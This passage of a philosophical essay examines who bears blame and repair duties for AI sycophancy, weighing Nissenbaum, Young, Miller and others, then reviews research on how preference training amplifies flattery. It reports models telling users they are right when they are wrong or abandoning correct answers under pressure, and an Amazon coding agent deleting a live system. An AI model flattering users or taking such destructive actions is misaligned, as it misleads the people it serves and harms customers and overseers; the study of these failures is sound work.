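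One response is to assign the remaining blame to the company, as List's account of group agents would allow, but there may be none left to assign. A driver who glances at her phone and hits a cyclist does far more harm than one who glances at her phone on an empty road, but she is no more careless. If blame depends on how badly people behaved, an ordinary lapse can cause a very large harm without anyone being to blame in proportion to the harm. Those responsible for the lapse would still be to blame for it.

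### Blame that exists but is hard to find

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that stop people from answering for harm done by computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates the barriers for machine learning.

| Barrier | In ordinary software | What machine learning adds |
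|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several teams write parts of a program and reuse other people's code | Different groups choose the data, train the model and monitor it, often starting from a model that another company trained |
| Bugs | Programmers treat errors as a natural hazard | Some errors really are a normal part of statistical methods, so the excuse is more believable |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine, which is like blaming the bullet for a shooting | Talk of "intelligent" systems makes the machine look like someone who could be at fault |
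| Ownership without liability | Companies own the software but disclaim responsibility in the licence | Companies also claim the data that passes through their servers, and refuse outside audits by citing trade secrets |

On Feinberg's account, which Nissenbaum relied on, a person is to blame for a harm only if she caused it and her conduct was faulty. Nissenbaum's barriers make it harder to establish that someone meets these conditions, but she may still meet them. So flattery can seem to be nobody's fault even when there are people to blame, because outsiders can't identify them or they haven't come forward.

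Tests for sycophancy had existed since 2022, so by 2025 a laboratory could hardly excuse flattery as an unavoidable "bug", though that may be the most tempting excuse. OpenAI wrote after the update that "our evals won't catch everything", which is true of any set of tests. But Cooper and colleagues point out that what counts as unavoidable changes over time, and that a new debugging tool can turn an inevitable error into a negligent one.

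An error rate can also serve as an excuse. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. When it misses one, its makers can say that it is working as promised, as if the 6% error rate were unavoidable. A laboratory could say the same about a model that agrees with 28% of its users' mistakes. But in the first section's example, training at a lower pressure would have reduced that rate to 6%, so the rate depends partly on the laboratory's choices.

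Cooper and colleagues also describe a newer version of the scapegoat, in which a company blames the user of its product, and give accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example. They add that a system's makers can shift blame to people who helped design it, even when those people are the ones harmed. Training on feedback gives every user a small part in designing the model, so a laboratory can always say that its users asked for the flattery. OpenAI could have used this defence in May 2025, but instead said that interpreting the feedback was its own job.

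Tracing harm through models built on other companies' models is difficult, but Cooper and colleagues regard it as a solvable technical problem. They propose auditing each stage of development separately to help connect a harm to the stage that caused it. OpenAI, for example, would record how sycophantic the model was before and after each change, and again once the changes were combined. An investigator could then tell whether the engineers' work was as harmless as it looked. For now, OpenAI can offer only what it called an early assessment.

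### Responsibility for how the work is organised

Even a real void usually has earlier causes, and somebody may be to blame for them. Ada, Ben and Cleo ended up with a model none of them wanted because the laboratory asked them about single answers and never asked what sort of assistant they would like. At OpenAI, managers divided up the engineers' work, and Thompson would hold those managers responsible when the parts combined badly. Braham and van Hees think we have reason to design institutions without voids, because people who know they will have to answer for a serious harm have a reason to prevent it from happening again.

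Medsker and Virmani give the example of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which the company assigned to fix a defect in a billing tool in December 2025. Kiro deleted the live system and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to "user error", because an engineer's permissions were too broad. But the engineer had no way to interrupt the agent once it started. Amazon required two people to approve changes made by human engineers and had never extended the rule to AI agents. Whoever was in charge of that rule seems a better candidate for blame than the engineer, and the same goes for whoever ran OpenAI's release process without a test for sycophancy.

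Shifting blame from individuals to the organisation can still leave no one responsible, because many people shape an organisation too. If OpenAI's release process grew piecemeal, perhaps nobody was responsible for the whole.

The claim that no one is fully to blame is a much better excuse for a first failure than for a second. Once a process has let a flattering model through, the people who run it know this can happen and can put someone in charge of preventing it. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over a model's behaviour even when users' ratings were good. If the company released another flattering model because nobody ran the tests, the managers who let the promise lapse would be to blame, though the engineers who made the individual changes might still have a good excuse.

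## The view that everyone involved owes a share of the repair

Even if nobody is fully to blame for flattery, somebody still has to correct it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for the guilty party is often a poor way to decide who should correct a problem. In her alternative, the social connection model, everyone who takes part in a process that produces injustice has a duty to help change it, whether or not they have done anything wrong. On this view, we can ask raters to help without accusing them of wrongdoing, and a laboratory has to help even if it has a good excuse for its part in the flattery.

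### Young's model

Young's main example is the clothing trade. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines. An importer passed the retailer's specifications to a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor. The contractor organised a chain of small factories, some of which sent work out to people's homes. A factory owner who pays too little can say that her competitors would otherwise undercut her, and the retailer can say that it doesn't own the factory. A shopper who buys a shirt has done nothing wrong by ordinary standards, but her purchase helps keep the system going.

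Young calls the usual approach the liability model. Under this model, responsibility falls on someone whose voluntary and informed act caused the harm, and that person can be blamed, punished or made to pay compensation. She would still use it against managers who break labour laws, but she thinks it isn't enough when harm comes from very many people following accepted rules. Under her own model, finding one party guilty doesn't release the others. The participants share a responsibility that mainly concerns what they do in the future, and they can meet it only by acting together.

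Young also uses the model to question practices that everyone regards as normal. Under the liability model, OpenAI's April 2025 update was a lapse, but the company had long trained its models on what users liked. Young would have us ask whether that practice is acceptable even when no update goes wrong.

Her model applies to most flattery only by analogy. It concerns structural injustice, which she defines as processes that put large groups under threat of domination, or deprive them of the means to develop their abilities, while others benefit. Overpraising a cover letter hardly meets that definition. A student who hears for years that her weak essays are excellent might be a better example, since she loses the criticism she needs while the laboratory gains a loyal customer. For most flattery, the duties are presumably lighter than those owed to garment workers.

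Young also assumes that we usually can't trace how much of the harm each act caused. A laboratory often could trace this, for instance by training a model with and without a particular reward signal and comparing the two. Ordinary blame can therefore apply more widely here than in the clothing trade.

### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

Some people owe more than others. Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) gives four grounds for telling people's responsibilities apart, summarised in a review by Malpas (2013). Power is the ability to influence the process. Privilege is what someone gains from it, and privileged people can also change their habits more easily, as Risse's review (2011) explains. Interest is a person's stake in ending the injustice. Collective ability is the capacity to act with others, especially through existing organisations.

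Surprisingly, the ground of interest gives victims a share of the duty. Young argues that garment workers have the strongest reason to change their conditions and know things that outsiders don't. She cites research finding that employer-run monitoring schemes that exclude workers often fail, or even harm them. She adds that workers who aren't free to organise can do their part only with other people's support. Chatbot users are in a similar position, except that they also contribute to the process that misleads them.

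| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Low: they apply guidelines that others write | Low: their pay doesn't generally depend on which answer wins | Low to moderate: they may use the assistants, but objecting could cost them work | Moderate: they share employers and guidelines |
| Volunteer voters | Low: each adds a few votes to a contest that others designed | Low: they get free answers | Moderate: a ranking that rewards flattery is less use to them | Low to moderate: they share a website but don't know one another |
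| Ordinary users | Low alone, higher in large numbers: laboratories watch whether they come back | Mixed: some enjoy the flattery that misleads them | High: they act on the bad advice | Low for most: they are scattered, though the #keep4o campaigners did organise |
| Laboratories | High: they choose the training signals and release the models | High: flattery can bring customers back | Mixed: flattery can raise usage but cost them trust | High: they have staff and procedures, and are few enough to agree on standards |
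| Leaderboard operators | Moderate: they set the rules of the contest but don't train the models | Moderate: laboratories pay them for evaluations | Mixed: flattery makes rankings less credible, but saying so could cost them customers | High: they can reach both voters and laboratories |

On Young's four grounds, laboratories owe the largest share, because they have the most power and the most to gain from leaving things as they are. But Young gives no formula for combining the grounds, and ranking high on one doesn't mean the same thing as ranking high on another. A user's strong interest in the repair is a reason for her to speak up, but it would be perverse to ask more of her the more a chatbot had misled her.

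*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* points out that the four grounds only help people who already have the responsibility decide what to do about it. They have that responsibility because they take part. So the table is a better guide to the kind of thing each party should do than to who owes something. The paper also argues that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. A researcher who has never rated an answer, but who could easily design a good test for flattery, seems to have some reason to design one, which suggests that taking part may not be necessary.

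### Where Miller's principles give a different answer

The political philosopher David Miller's account of remedial responsibility can explain the researcher's duty more easily. *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) asks who has a special obligation to put a bad situation right. Miller considers four connections that might give someone this obligation: she causally contributed to the situation, she is morally responsible for it, she has the capacity to remedy it, or she belongs to the same community as the people who are suffering. He thinks that none of these works as the only principle. Capacity alone, for instance, ignores how the situation came about. He holds that any of the four can create an obligation, and that when several parties have some connection, we have to weigh the strength of each.

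Suppose two laboratories have equally flattering models, the same number of users, the same income and equally good engineers. One released its model over its own testers' objections, while the other took every reasonable precaution and was unlucky. Both laboratories have the same share of the duty under Young's four grounds, but the first has a larger share under Miller's principles, because it is to blame as well as able to help.

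The two accounts also differ about users. A woman who took bad advice from a chatbot and has never rated a response has a strong interest in change. On Young's account, that gives her a reason to help with the repair, as long as using the product counts as taking part in the process that caused the harm. Interest isn't one of Miller's four principles. She contributed little or nothing and can't alter the model, so under those principles she at most owes something to other users as members of the same community, if they form one.

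Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory can leave those who caused a harm, and are to blame for it, with no duty to remedy it. He is writing about states, but a laboratory that publishes an open model could be in the same position. Once other companies are running their own copies, only those companies can change them. If the capacity to repair outweighs everything else, the companies must fix a fault they didn't create. A sensible answer is for the companies to correct their copies and the laboratory to help pay.

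According to Dzah, Miller had six factors by 2007. One addition is benefit, which brings his list closer to Young's, which includes privilege. The other is outcome responsibility, which Guljar (2026) explains in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* with the example of a careful driver who hits a pedestrian. The driver isn't to blame, but the injury is still the outcome of her driving. An engineer whose harmless-looking change helped make a model flatter people would be in much the same position and have more reason than a stranger to help fix the problem.

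Miller's account seems better for dividing the duty among laboratories, since it would be odd to ignore what each did. Young's is more useful for raters, most of whom have done nothing blameworthy.

### Whether a crowd can have a duty to organise

Young says that people can fulfill a shared responsibility only by acting together, but most raters have never met. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random collection of individuals can sometimes be morally responsible. In one of her cases, strangers on a train watch one passenger strangle another, though together they could easily stop the attacker. Held considers them responsible for failing to act because any reasonable person could see what to do and that it would probably work.

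In another of Held's cases, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They can't agree on how to move the beams, and he dies. The right method wasn't obvious, so we can't hold them responsible for failing to use it. But Held thinks they can be responsible for failing to form a group that could choose one.

Raters face a problem with no obvious remedy, as the pedestrians do, but raters can't see the victim or each other. Schmid argues that strangers can be to blame for not teaming up if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. A user who gives a kind reply a thumbs up lacks this knowledge, but annotators on the same project may have it if they keep noticing that their guideline rewards unearned praise.

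More recent philosophers disagree about who would hold a duty of this kind. Stephanie Collins argues in *Group Duties* (2019) that a crowd can't have a duty, because only a group with its own way of making decisions can. Its members may each have a duty to coordinate, which means acting in response to one another in order to bring about the result. Anne Schwenkenbecher argues in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021) that people can hold an obligation jointly without forming an organisation. They must have reason to believe that a joint effort would work best, and be able to settle on individual contributions that fit together.

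In the invented case, Ada, Ben and Cleo each want frankness about a different subject and get flattery about all three. Schwenkenbecher could say that the three together ought to tell the laboratory what they want. Collins would say that Ada ought to respond to Ben and Cleo in a way that makes such a message likely, and that each of them ought to do the same for the other two. The two views differ little in practice. On either, Ada needs a way to find out what the others think, and at present only the laboratory could give her one.

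Raters who organise can achieve more than each would expect from looking at her own vote. In the invented example of a million comparisons, 550,000 votes for agreeing with a mistaken user produced a model that agreed 88% of the time. If 50,000 of those votes switched to the correction, the votes would be evenly split and the model would agree 50% of the time, as it did before training. Out of a billion replies to mistaken users, about 381 million fewer would tell them they were right.

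If 50,000 switches each prevented 4,200 replies, as one switch alone does, they would prevent 210 million. The actual total is nearly twice that because a switch has more effect as the votes approach an even split, and the last one prevents about 10,000 replies.

An agreement to vote a certain way would spoil the data, since the laboratory wants to know what people really think, and a group that wanted more flattery could do the same. Voters would do better to agree on how carefully they judge, for example by checking the facts before they choose. Annotators could report a bad guideline together, so that no single annotator looks careless. Users could campaign as the supporters of GPT-4o did, but for an assistant that corrects them. These demands are modest, and most users may only need to support such a campaign if somebody starts one.

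### Whether a duty without blame lets repeat offenders off

In her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagrees with Young about people who have a duty to help change things and don't do it. Nussbaum says of such a person, in a sentence that Guljar quotes, that "when the relevant time passes, she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". If we refuse ever to say this, a laboratory could neglect its share year after year without its past neglect counting against it.

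Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, add that assigning shares by ability alone would be unfair and create bad incentives. They imagine a country that can't afford to improve working conditions because it has wasted its money on the military, so more prudent countries have to pay more. Similarly, a laboratory that never hired anyone to study flattery is less able to correct it than one that did. If ability alone fixes the shares, the careful laboratory owes more because it was careful, and every laboratory has a reason to put off hiring people to study the problem.

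Young objects to blame largely on practical grounds. She thinks people who feel accused look for excuses or for someone else to accuse, and that executives whom activists blame for sweatshops become indignant and do nothing. Guljar defends her by citing *Shame and Guilt*, a 2002 book by the psychologists June Tangney and Ronda Dearing, as evidence that both emotions often make people defensive. But Tangney and Dearing found that it is mainly shame that has this effect. People who feel guilty about a particular act are more inclined to make amends, which tends to support Nussbaum.

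Blame can also work on companies. Barry and Ferracioli think the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly because it blamed firms such as Nike, and that this made ordinary shoppers more willing to act. OpenAI withdrew its update after a weekend of public complaints and ridicule, and within days promised to test for sycophancy. This is only one case, and the company had its own reasons to act, but the criticism plainly didn't make it resist change.

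Guljar also replies that public pressure can hold the powerful to account without appealing to guilt. He would allow sanctions, such as disqualifying executives, when they help to change an unjust structure. But disqualifying an executive who had done nothing wrong seems unfair, so this reply seems to depend on blame after all.

Nussbaum is right that someone who wasn't to blame for the flattery can still be to blame for knowingly neglecting the duty to correct it. Young can accept this with little change to her view, because she never gave up the liability model.

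### Whether sharing the duty weakens it

When hundreds of millions of people share a duty, each of them may come to feel that it is nobody's. *Patriarchal Bargains and Responsibility for Structural Injustice* (Cesarano, 2023) discusses the related worry that people will use the differences Young draws between individual circumstances to evade their duties. A laboratory could use the idea of shared responsibility in the same way, asking its users to give better feedback instead of changing how it uses the feedback it has.

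But a person's duty to prevent harm, like their blame, generally doesn't shrink when others share it. Held later wrote that the responsibility of a random gathering is "distributed among the group members". Radenovic (2024) calls the wording careless and denies that people who calmly watch someone drown divide the responsibility among themselves. A strong swimmer on a crowded beach has as much reason to go in as she would with only one other person there, unless somebody else is already going in.

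Barry and Ferracioli make the same point about the liability model, under which one contributor's reasons to address a harm don't weaken because others contributed too. They would also hold fewer people responsible than Young does. On their view, the burden should fall on those who help sustain the unjust rules and can learn about reforms without great difficulty. This would include every large laboratory and probably Arena, but not most users, who have no practical way of learning how their clicks affect training.

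McKeown (2024), in *With Power Comes Responsibility*, also holds the powerful chiefly responsible. She distinguishes injustice that nobody intended from avoidable injustice, which powerful agents could relieve but don't, and deliberate injustice, which they keep going because it benefits them. Flattery may have begun as an unintended result of training on approval. Now that laboratories know about it and can test for it, any flattery they could reasonably remove but don't is avoidable. It would be deliberate only if a laboratory kept it to increase usage, and the evidence about OpenAI doesn't show that.

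The worry about dilution is therefore a better objection to how companies might use Young's model than to the model itself. It does suggest that laboratories and leaderboards should act first, by telling raters what their ratings reward. They have most of that information, and raters can't judge more carefully or ask for something different without it. A laboratory that withholds it has little basis for complaining that its users aren't doing their share.

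## Does human approval cause the flattery?

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that people's approval helps cause models to flatter users. If it doesn't, the case against raters fails, and asking them to judge more carefully won't achieve much. If training turns a slight preference into a strong habit, raters do contribute, but whoever sets up the training has far more influence on the result. To decide between these possibilities, we need to know how sycophantic a model is before anyone rates its answers, how strongly people prefer agreement, and whether training amplifies that preference.

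### The evidence that started the debate

Much of the case against human approval goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). In this study, Anthropic researchers tested five assistants of the time on four tasks: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants commented more positively on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem if the user said that she liked it or had written it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but added that she was really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, and the largest drop was in Llama 2. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although each could name the right poet if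 asked.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but this alone doesn't show that the feedback made them sycophantic. So Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more polite, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer they picked. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked.

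The researchers also compared sycophantic answers with correct ones, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because they were the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections were curt (one read "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"). A correction that explained the user's error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer. But on the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

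Crowdworkers made the same choice between explained corrections and sycophantic answers, without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the misconception, so the sycophantic answers didn't flatter them. When they chose the sycophantic answer, a persuasive falsehood had probably fooled them, which is more forgivable than a taste for flattery.

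Optimizing for the reward model's scores had mixed effects. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. The model that became Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The researchers concluded only that human preferences are probably part of the cause.

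### When training amplifies a preference

In the first section's invented example, a 55% preference for agreement became a much stronger habit. Shapira and colleagues prove when this happens in general. Take a question on which the user is mistaken, and let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with her and 0 for one that corrects her. Ideal training weights each answer by e^(β × reward), as in the first section, so

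change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward)

where the covariance and the average are taken over the base model's own answers. The denominator is always positive. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers tend to get the larger weights.

When the pressure β is low, the formula simplifies to

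change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is how often the base model agrees. Shapira and colleagues call the difference in the last bracket the mean reward gap. The factor p × (1 − p) shows how much depends on the model's starting point. It is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.05 for one that agrees 5% of the time, so the same votes and the same gentle pressure move the first model five times as far. If the base model never agrees with the mistake, there is nothing to amplify.

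The reward gap comes only from votes on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, because a vote between two agreeing answers gives no information about whether agreeing is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's reward equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, or ln(share choosing agreement / share choosing correction). The average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs is the mean reward gap, and gentle training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when this average is positive.

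Training can reduce flattery even when most raters prefer it. Suppose a base model agrees half the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections by 60% to 40%, but the tenth is so clear that 99% of them prefer it to the agreeing answer. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09 because the strong preference for the clear correction outweighs the slight preferences for agreement over the other nine. At a pressure of 1, the model's rate of agreement falls from 50% to 9%, since training makes the clear correction far more likely.

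Training can increase flattery even when most votes go against it. Suppose a model has one way of correcting the user and ten equally likely ways of agreeing with her. Raters prefer the correction to nine of these by 60% to 40%, but the tenth is so charming that 95% prefer it to the correction. The correction wins most comparisons, and the average log-odds in favor of agreeing is −0.07, so very gentle training makes the model slightly less sycophantic. At a pressure of 1, however, the model agrees 71% of the time, and about three-quarters of those answers are the charming one. The same votes can therefore reduce or increase flattery, depending on the pressure the laboratory chooses.

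These results assume that the reward model can reproduce the votes exactly. If it can't, Shapira and colleagues show that amplification under gentle training is still guaranteed when the average log-odds is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if raters' preferences on mixed pairs and the reward model's predictions of them all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, the average log-odds must exceed 0.22 to guarantee amplification. A uniform preference of 55% gives 0.20, so amplification is possible but not guaranteed.

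The researchers tested how often real rewards favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts, so the correcting answers scored higher on most of the rest.

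They also tested whether this tilt predicts behaviour. They drew several answers to each prompt from a model that had not been through RLHF and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N selection. Drawing more answers selects more strongly for reward without retraining the model. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, drawing more made the selected answers more sycophantic, and on the other prompts it made them less so. This is evidence that the tilt in rewards affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that human votes produced the tilt, because the experiment started from finished reward models.

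### How strongly people prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), has the best measurement of the votes themselves. The researchers sampled human comparisons from three collections and had an AI model grade how far each answer agreed with the user. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of some 400 test examples. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, the Meta researchers also graded whether the user's claim was sound, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't flattery.

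| Source of the votes | Winner agreed more | Winner agreed less | Gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Excluding comparisons where both answers agreed with the user equally, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter, because the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

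Bhattacharjee and colleagues are right about the simple story, but a weak preference in the votes needn't have a weak effect on the model. Excluding ties, the preference in two of the collections is larger than the 55% in the invented example. They also point out that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could learn that agreement is good in general and reward it even when the user is wrong. They didn't train any models on the votes, so nobody knows how much of this would happen.

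The figure for Arena's voters on invalid moral claims is the most troubling one in the table. Their preference for agreeable answers also roughly doubled when more was at stake, from 7.8 points to 16.3, while the preference among HH-RLHF's raters fell from 12.5 to 2.9. One possible reason is that Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this increases the reward for sycophancy, because a person who wrote a mistaken prompt probably believes it and will favour an answer that agrees. A rater who didn't write the prompt may not share the mistake.

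The conjecture is untested. Arena's result fits it, but the three collections also differ in their subjects, models and instructions, and HH-RLHF has a larger gap overall. A proper test would have two groups rate the same answers, with only one group having written the prompts. The result would matter most for user signals, since nearly every thumbs up comes from the person who asked the question.

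The wording of the question also seems to matter. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that people used to rate how sycophantic a chatbot had been in conversations about personal and moral topics. People can therefore recognise at least some flattery when asked about it. A laboratory that asks only which answer they like better doesn't collect this judgment, and may assume that people who like a pleasant answer approve of everything in it.

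User signals can reward flattery even when no user approves of it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots that were already in public use, reports that people usually gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation. Chatbots also tend to flatter people and wish them a good night at that point. Reward models trained on these ratings learned to favour such language, although the users may only have been pleased with the help they got earlier. The developers judged these reward models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning and used them only as an extra score when choosing among finished answers.

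### Sycophancy before anyone rates an answer

If models flatter before a laboratory uses any ratings, approval can't be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts early evidence of this from Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist later ran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and got a different result. *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* reports that two of them sided with the user 56.7% and 52.6% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The models that Perez and colleagues described as having had no RLHF may already have learned from examples of a polite assistant, which would explain some of the difference.

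Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF in which a model learns to imitate good answers, can make the model more agreeable. According to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Google's Flan-PaLM-8B, which had been through this kind of training, repeated users' opinions 26% more often than its base model did.

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers have disagreed partly because they were measuring different behaviours. They tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Even the base models shifted towards an answer the user suggested, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training changed the size of these shifts but rarely their order. However, when a user merely objected to an answer the model had already given, base models mostly kept their answer, while every later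 version gave it up more often. In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models. They gave each one a moral story and a ready-made verdict, then had the user disagree. Most of the models already tended to yield to the user before supervised fine-tuning, and later stages could strengthen or weaken that tendency. A model that yields before fine-tuning may not have learned to do so from ordinary internet text. In OLMo 3 7B, the amount by which disagreement raised the chance of a reversed verdict jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers had added instruction-style data.

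*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the claim that raters are to blame. The researchers ran three tests on three open models at each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

| Behaviour | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
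| Drops a correct answer under pressure | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
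| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training made the model more sycophantic in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The base models' high rates on the first test seem to conflict with Yao and colleagues' findings, but those rates are the least reliable figures in the table because Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful objections and their base models often wrote malformed replies.

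Yang and colleagues infer that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than people's preferences. That may be true of these three models, but a large part of their fine-tuning data came from stronger models that had been through preference training. Human approval could have shaped those models' answers, which the smaller models then imitated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

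### Preference training without people

A more basic reason these results can't clear human raters is that most of the preference data didn't come from people. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* how the developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 obtained this data. For nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers labelled an answer from a large model as the winner and an answer from a much smaller one as the loser. GPT-4.1 judged most of the others. Tülu 3's developers used an AI judge throughout, so results from its preference stage show the effect of training on AI-made comparisons but very little about the effect of training on people's votes.

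Blank and colleagues found that before preference training, OLMo 3 abandoned 12% of its correct answers when a user objected. After the training, it abandoned 32%. On the harsher test that Yang and colleagues used, the same stage added only 3.3 percentage points to a rate that was already above 60%. Yet the training comparisons didn't reward agreement with mistakes. When exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

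The habit of giving in to objections seems to have come from the large model that wrote many of the winning answers. That model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the losing answers. A model trained only on pairs from these two gave in 35% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the winners and losers, the rate was 0.6%. Removing the most suspicious examples didn't help, which suggests that the habit came from slight differences across the whole collection.

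This complicates Shapira and colleagues' account. Their theorems concern agreement in the answers raters compare, but here those comparisons favoured correction. The theorems aren't wrong, since OLMo 3 learned a different behaviour (giving in after an objection) by a method with no separate reward model. But a laboratory that checked whether its comparisons rewarded agreement would have found no problem, and could still have ended up with a more sycophantic model.

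A laboratory can also put the preference into its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading criteria for 20 attractive values, including empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some small models with AI graders that followed these criteria and others with graders that followed the opposite criteria. Models trained on the attractive values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random had no consistent effect. So the experiment shows only that well-meaning instructions can produce some flattery without any human votes.

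### How much each stage contributes

There is no single percentage of the flattery added by preference training that we can attribute to raters. In the formula for gentle training, the base model's behaviour, the raters' preference and the pressure are multiplied together. If any one of them were zero, the whole effect would disappear, so the whole effect could be attributed to any of them. We can ask only how much the result would change if one of them were different.

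Measured this way, each stage's contribution varies a lot between models and behaviours. In the figures from Yang and colleagues, practically all the increase in protecting users' self-image came before preference training. For siding with users' opinions, about a third of Tülu 3's increase came during preference training, but only a tenth of OLMo 3's. More than half of OLMo 3's increase came in a final stage that rewarded answers software could check, where nobody's approval was directly involved. The measured effect of preference training ranges from a fall of about 6 percentage points to the 20-point rise that Blank and colleagues found.

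Some of the flattery arises after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the user's question, as an assistant with a memory might. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Earlier training presumably made some models more susceptible than others, but the company that runs the assistant decides whether to supply the profile.

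A training stage can also matter a great deal without changing a model's average sycophancy. Huang and Cai found that models with the same base gave way to users on different questions, depending on how their developers had trained them afterwards. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When a user disagreed with Hermes 3 about the story, the chance that it would abandon its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own model, built on the same Llama base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. Even if most of a model's sycophancy predates this later training, the training may determine which users get a bad answer.

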